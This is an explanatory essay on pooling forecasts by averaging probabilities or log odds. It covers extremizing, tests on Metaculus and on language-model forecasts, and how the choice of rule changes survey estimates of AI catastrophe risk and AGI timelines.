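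Mennen was wrong to say "always", though. With two forecasts, averaging log odds never gives a result closer to 50% than averaging probabilities does, but with three it can. Forecasts of 1%, 90% and 90% average to 60.3% as probabilities, but averaging their log odds gives 48.3%. Here the 1% forecast outweighs the two 90% forecasts, which is a different effect from making the group's view more confident. Sevilla made the same general point when he replied that averaging log odds is more than an extreme version of averaging probabilities.

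The underconfidence can come from the averaging itself. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of different forecasts needs extremizing even if each forecaster is calibrated. For example, suppose one forecaster always knows the answer and says 0% or 100%, while another knows nothing and always says 50% about events that happen half the time. Both are calibrated, but their average is always 25% or 75%, and the events at 25% never happen while those at 75% always do.

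This may explain a later result of SimonM's. By the site's own measure, the Metaculus community's underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterward. Yet on 330 more recent questions, averaging log odds still had a log score of 0.290, against 0.310 for averaging probabilities. The gap had hardly changed. It should have shrunk if underconfident forecasters were the whole explanation, but any underconfidence caused by the averaging itself would remain.

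### How far to extremize, and from where

SimonM was skeptical of extremizing. A factor of 2.5 had worsened the log score in the first Metaculus test, from 0.370 to 0.386. Sevilla then tried 1.5, which scored best. SimonM replied that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they are perfectly calibrated, and that this is weak evidence that it will improve future ones, because forecasters learn to correct their underconfidence. Metaculus users can also see each other's forecasts, so they have less independent information for extremizing to account for.

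Sevilla was about 70% confident that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would improve forecasts on the next 100. SimonM tested this on past questions, refitting the factor as each new question came in. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the fitted rule did only slightly better than plain averaging of log odds. SimonM called the two about indistinguishable and offered to bet against Sevilla at 70% odds.

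Sevilla changed his mind about extremizing because of a factor that didn't need fitting. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the method with the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that each further forecast adds less than the one before. Their factor rises with the number of forecasters, from 1.29 for two to 1.53 for five, and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, for large groups. They measure a method's improvement over the prior as a share of the improvement possible for someone who has all the experts' evidence. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34% of that improvement, and extremizing the average raises the guarantee to 41%.

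Sevilla applied their factor to averaged log odds and got scores of 0.111 and 0.351 on his 899 questions, about as good as the scores from his best fitted factor. This result is better evidence for extremizing than the success of a factor chosen in hindsight, but it is weak evidence for averaging log odds. The theorem is about ordinary averages of numerical estimates, such as forecasts of economic growth. A probability is such an estimate, of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the theorem applies directly to averaged probabilities and only by analogy to log odds. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data.

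Other models lead to extremizing log odds more directly, but they don't determine the factor. Moss (2023), in *Extremizing with the logistic model*, assumes that forecasters use only a fraction of the available information, so their log odds are on average only that fraction of what they should be. Dividing by the fraction corrects this, and a fraction of 0.58 gives the factor of 1.73. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study two experts with independent evidence and a prior that the person pooling doesn't know. Their rule multiplies each expert's log odds by a constant and adds the results. With a constant of 0.56, this is the same as extremizing the average by a factor of only 1.12.

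Neyman and Roughgarden's method extremizes away from the prior, which need not be 50%. Sevilla tried this too, with a baseline of 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved positively. The scores improved to 0.106 and 0.340, the best of any method he tested. He had calculated the 36% from the same questions, but the share had been fairly stable over time. He still recommended this version more hesitantly, mainly because he knew of no academic precedent for it.

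Mennen preferred extremizing from the historical rate rather than from 50%. If forecasters have independent evidence that moves them away from a shared prior, extremizing should push the result further from that prior. The choice matters a great deal for rare events. If the pooled forecast is 5% and the extremizing factor is 1.73, extremizing from 50% lowers the forecast to 0.6%, but extremizing from a historical rate of 1% raises it to 15%.

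A good baseline is hard to find for a question without a clear historical rate. Mennen suggested using earlier forecasts of the same question, or asking a second group trained in forecasting who know little about the subject. The second group's forecast would serve as the prior, and comparing the experts' forecasts with it would show how far their knowledge had moved them.

### Forecasts by language models

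The case for log odds looks weaker in recent tests on language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and other real-world data. The researchers sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and tested 1,121 pairs of weaker models to see whether the two together could match the best model in their group. For two of the pooling rules, they fitted weights to half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

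| | Matched or beat the best model | Within 5% of its Brier score | Matched or beat both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Averaging log odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted weights on log odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, neither average is clearly better. With fitted weights, combining probabilities does much better, but the weights didn't have to add up to one, so this isn't quite a comparison of two averages. Weights on probabilities that add up to less than one lower every forecast, which helps if the models overestimate how often things happen. Scaling log odds can't make that correction, because it only moves a forecast towards or away from 50%. The test also used the Brier score, while the advantage of log odds on Metaculus was clearer under the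 log score.

Results are similar when the forecasts being averaged come from the same system. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It did have the practical advantage of being less affected by failed runs, which count as forecasts of 50%. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, averaging probabilities lowers the combined forecast by nine percentage points, while averaging log odds lowers it by only about four. However, a mistaken forecast near 0% or 100% does more damage when averaging log odds.

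The choice between two fixed formulas may matter less when there are enough past forecasts to learn from. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Igor Douven, who combined the forecasts of fifteen language models. Logistic regression and neural networks trained on the models' forecasts did better than both the individual models and the classical pooling rules.

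## What the choice does to estimates of AI risk and timelines

The two averages can give very different estimates of AI risk, because people's forecasts of it range from nearly zero to nearly certain. In 2022 a grant-maker called the Future Fund offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. It gave a 15% chance that AI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, gave a headline estimate of 1.6%, far below the fund's 7% threshold for a major change. Averaging the probabilities instead gives about 9.7% from the same data, which is above the threshold.

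### From 42 answers to 1.6%

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The survey split the path to catastrophe into six steps, adapted from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. Respondents estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Froolow pooled the estimates for each step by averaging their log odds. In the table, "aligned" means that the AI pursues the goals its makers intended.

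| Step | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps happen (the product) | 18.7% |

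Froolow thought the 18.7% was misleading because it ignores how uncertain each step is. Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no signs of aliens. The method picks one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Averaging the log odds of the 5,000 products gives 1.6%.

The result is so low because one low answer pulls down the product, and no high answer can make up for it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%. About half of the random combinations gave a risk below 3%. Some were as low as one in a million, and such small values greatly reduce the average log odds.

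Averaging log odds doesn't work if anyone answers 0% or 100%, because the log odds are then infinite. Froolow changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, assuming that people who give these answers mean "almost certain". As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. The 1% floor is also arbitrary. With a floor of 0.1%, each 0% answer would have lowered the final estimate by roughly another twentieth.

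Other extreme answers had a larger effect. When a commenter asked about outliers, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Froolow's replies to other commenters make it possible to compare the two averages at different stages of the calculation:

| | Averaging log odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
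| Multiply random combinations of answers, then pool | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then pool | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Averaging probabilities gives the same result in the first two rows because, when the answers are combined at random, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Averaging log odds gives results that differ by a factor of more than ten, because a very high answer can offset a very low one within a single step but not after the answers have been multiplied.

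The third row shows what random mixing does. One commenter imagined a respondent, Aida, who gives every step a 10% probability, and another, Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers at random before averaging lowers this to 2.6%, because most combinations contain several of Aida's answers. Mixing makes sense if Aida could be right about some steps and Bjorn about others, but much less sense if they disagree about something that affects every step, such as how powerful AI will be.

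Froolow agreed that this was the essay's biggest limitation, but thought the correlations between respondents' answers were too small to overturn the conclusion. In the third row, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the average probability, which suggests that the correlations do affect the size of the estimate. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Averaging the log odds of those estimates gives 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% that the same method gives for the respondents' multiplied answers, so the form of the question can evidently matter as much as the pooling method.

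### Which number to bet on

The commenter rossry accepted that the distribution of risks was worth studying, but denied that 1.6% was the right probability to draw from it. In rossry's example, you flip two coins and win if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

Someone offers you a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and you should take it. Averaging the log odds of 1% and 49% gives about 9.0%, which makes the bet look like an average loss of $11. (rossry wrote 9.85%, but that figure is the odds, not the probability.)

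The example is a mixture, the case in which Sevilla would also average probabilities. If the 5,000 products describe worlds we might be living in, the same reasoning applies to them. Another commenter made the point using the essay's estimate of a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

rossry suggested a compromise. He would average log odds to combine different people's estimates of each step, work out the resulting distribution of overall risk, and then take the plain average of that distribution to decide how to act. This is sensible when each step remains uncertain after you have combined the people's views. It is hard to apply to Froolow's simulation, where all the uncertainty comes from differences between respondents. Pooling the respondents first leaves no distribution to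 average, only the 18.7%.

Froolow had a weak preference for log odds but cared more about the distribution than about either summary. Froolow pointed out that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but nobody should make trousers to fit that average. Froolow also gave the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, until the owner learns that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance and all others have 1%. The owner should then find out who wired the house, because the right response is different in each case.

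rossry replied that splitting a probability into a distribution adds nothing by itself. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. The split is useful only if it corresponds to something you can find out or change. In the house example it does. In Froolow's survey it is unclear whether a low answer describes a safe world or one person's optimism. In any case, Froolow's argument is a reason to investigate further, not a reason to bet at 1.6%.

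### A prize worth 500

Toby Ord had raised a similar problem under Sevilla's September 2021 post. Suppose you can choose between something worth 10 for certain and a chance at a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning the prize at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and is the better choice. Averaging the log odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and the certain option is better.

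Ord then lowered the second forecast to 0.0000001%. The gamble is still worth 25 if you average the probabilities, but if you average the log odds, it isn't worth taking even for a prize of 500,000. Ord thought it was crazy to refuse the gamble when one of the two experts gives it a 10% chance of success.

Sevilla was not entirely persuaded. He thought Ord was implicitly assuming that only one of the experts was right. Later in the discussion he argued that a pooled probability should be your best estimate given the forecasts, which doesn't depend on what you plan to do with it.

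Sevilla is right about that. A bigger prize makes a mistake worse, but it doesn't make either expert more likely to be correct. Ord's example is better understood as a test of how far you trust very small probabilities. Another commenter said a good forecaster would almost never give such an extreme probability without strong evidence, so it deserves a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientists often report whatever their calculation gives, without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. If he is right about the experts in question, averaging log odds gives their most overconfident forecasts the most influence.

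### Yearly chances and timelines

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can be pooled using the chance for each year or for a longer period. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and another gives it 1%. Over ten years, these chances become 65.1% and 9.6%.

| Chance of AGI within ten years | Pool the ten-year chances | Pool the yearly chances and hold the result constant |
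|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 37.3% | 43.2% |
| Averaging log odds | 30.8% | 28.1% |

The first row shows the mismatch that Mennen explained using an institution's yearly risk of failure. Each year without AGI is evidence for the lower forecast, so the pooled yearly chance should fall, from 5.5% in the first year to 3.5% by the eleventh. With that adjustment, the ten-year total is 37.3% whether you pool the yearly chances or the ten-year ones.

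Averaging log odds cannot be fixed this way. Sevilla also considered a third version of the logarithmic approach, which pools the forecasters' whole distributions of arrival times with a geometric mean. The pooled distribution again has a constant rate, the average of the two original rates. In this example, it is 5.6% a year, or 43.8% over ten years. The logarithmic approach can therefore give a ten-year probability of 28.1%, 30.8% or 43.8%, depending on whether you pool the forecasts for one year, ten years or the full range of dates.

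Which average is higher also depends on the time horizon. Over 50 years, the first forecaster's chance is 99.5% and the second's is 39.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives 69.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 91.8%. Log odds gave the lower figure at ten years, but at 50 years they give the higher one because the first forecaster's near-certainty outweighs the second's doubt. The pooled chance reaches 50% between the 17th and 18th years under both rules. Two forecasts average to 50% as probabilities exactly when they do as log odds, so with two forecasters both rules give the same median arrival date.

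Ord gave an example in which averaging yearly probabilities produces a badly wrong estimate of how long an institution will last. One expert puts its chance of failing each year at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The average probability, 5.05%, implies an expected lifespan of about 20 years, and averaging the log odds implies about 100. Ord preferred to work out the expected lifespan under each expert's forecast, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505.

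Mennen's mixture can also be applied to the expected wait for AGI. The two AGI forecasters expect waits of 10 and 100 years, so the mixture gives 55 years. Assuming that the 5.5% chance for the first year stays constant is a mistake, and would give 18 years instead.

### How surveys and forecasting sites pool

The best-known collections of AI forecasts mostly report the median instead of using Mennen's rule or Sevilla's. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts and reports that "the median expert" expects AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030.

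Metaculus also uses a median for its main community forecast, giving more weight to recent predictions. In November 2024 it retired a more elaborate forecast that adjusted for each user's record. On questions that resolved in 2021, that forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community forecast. Metaculus does not force the medians for mutually exclusive outcomes to add up to 100%, so its forecasts can have the inconsistency that Mennen objected to in averaging log odds.

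The main exception is a large survey of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, whose authors averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the latest round using the median. The choice matters a great deal for one question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people:

| Chance of full automation | Mean answer | Median answer |
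|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| Within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

Most respondents thought automation within 20 years very unlikely, but a minority gave it a high probability. The mean depends on how high the minority's answers are, while the median would be the same if those answers were only slightly above 2%. If one of the two groups is right and you can't tell which, the mean is the better guide. The median is safer if you suspect some people answered carelessly.

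Adamczewski could not average log odds directly, because too many of the probabilities were 0% or 100%. He tried limiting how extreme the probabilities could be, but the result depended heavily on the limit. With limits of about 10% and 90%, averaging log odds gave roughly the same curve as averaging the original probabilities. He chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether you pool the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement.

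The wording of the question also had a very large effect. The averaged forecast reached 50% by 2047 for the question about all tasks, but not until 2116 for the question about all occupations.

Before pooling, it also helps to check that the numbers are probabilities of the event. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its expert panel, at first reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say it was. The institute corrected the post after readers noticed the error.

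### Forecasts nobody can score in time

You can compare pooling rules by their past accuracy on ordinary questions, as the Metaculus tests did, but not on human extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, described a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. It will take many decades to find out which group was more accurate, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts if extinction happens.

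The tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates, but that is little help in choosing how to average forecasts, because it shows who understood the other forecasters, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

Scores on other questions are also a poor test of very small probabilities, where the two averages differ most. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. A test of only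 rare events would need fewer, but you would still have to decide whether those events were similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to apply.
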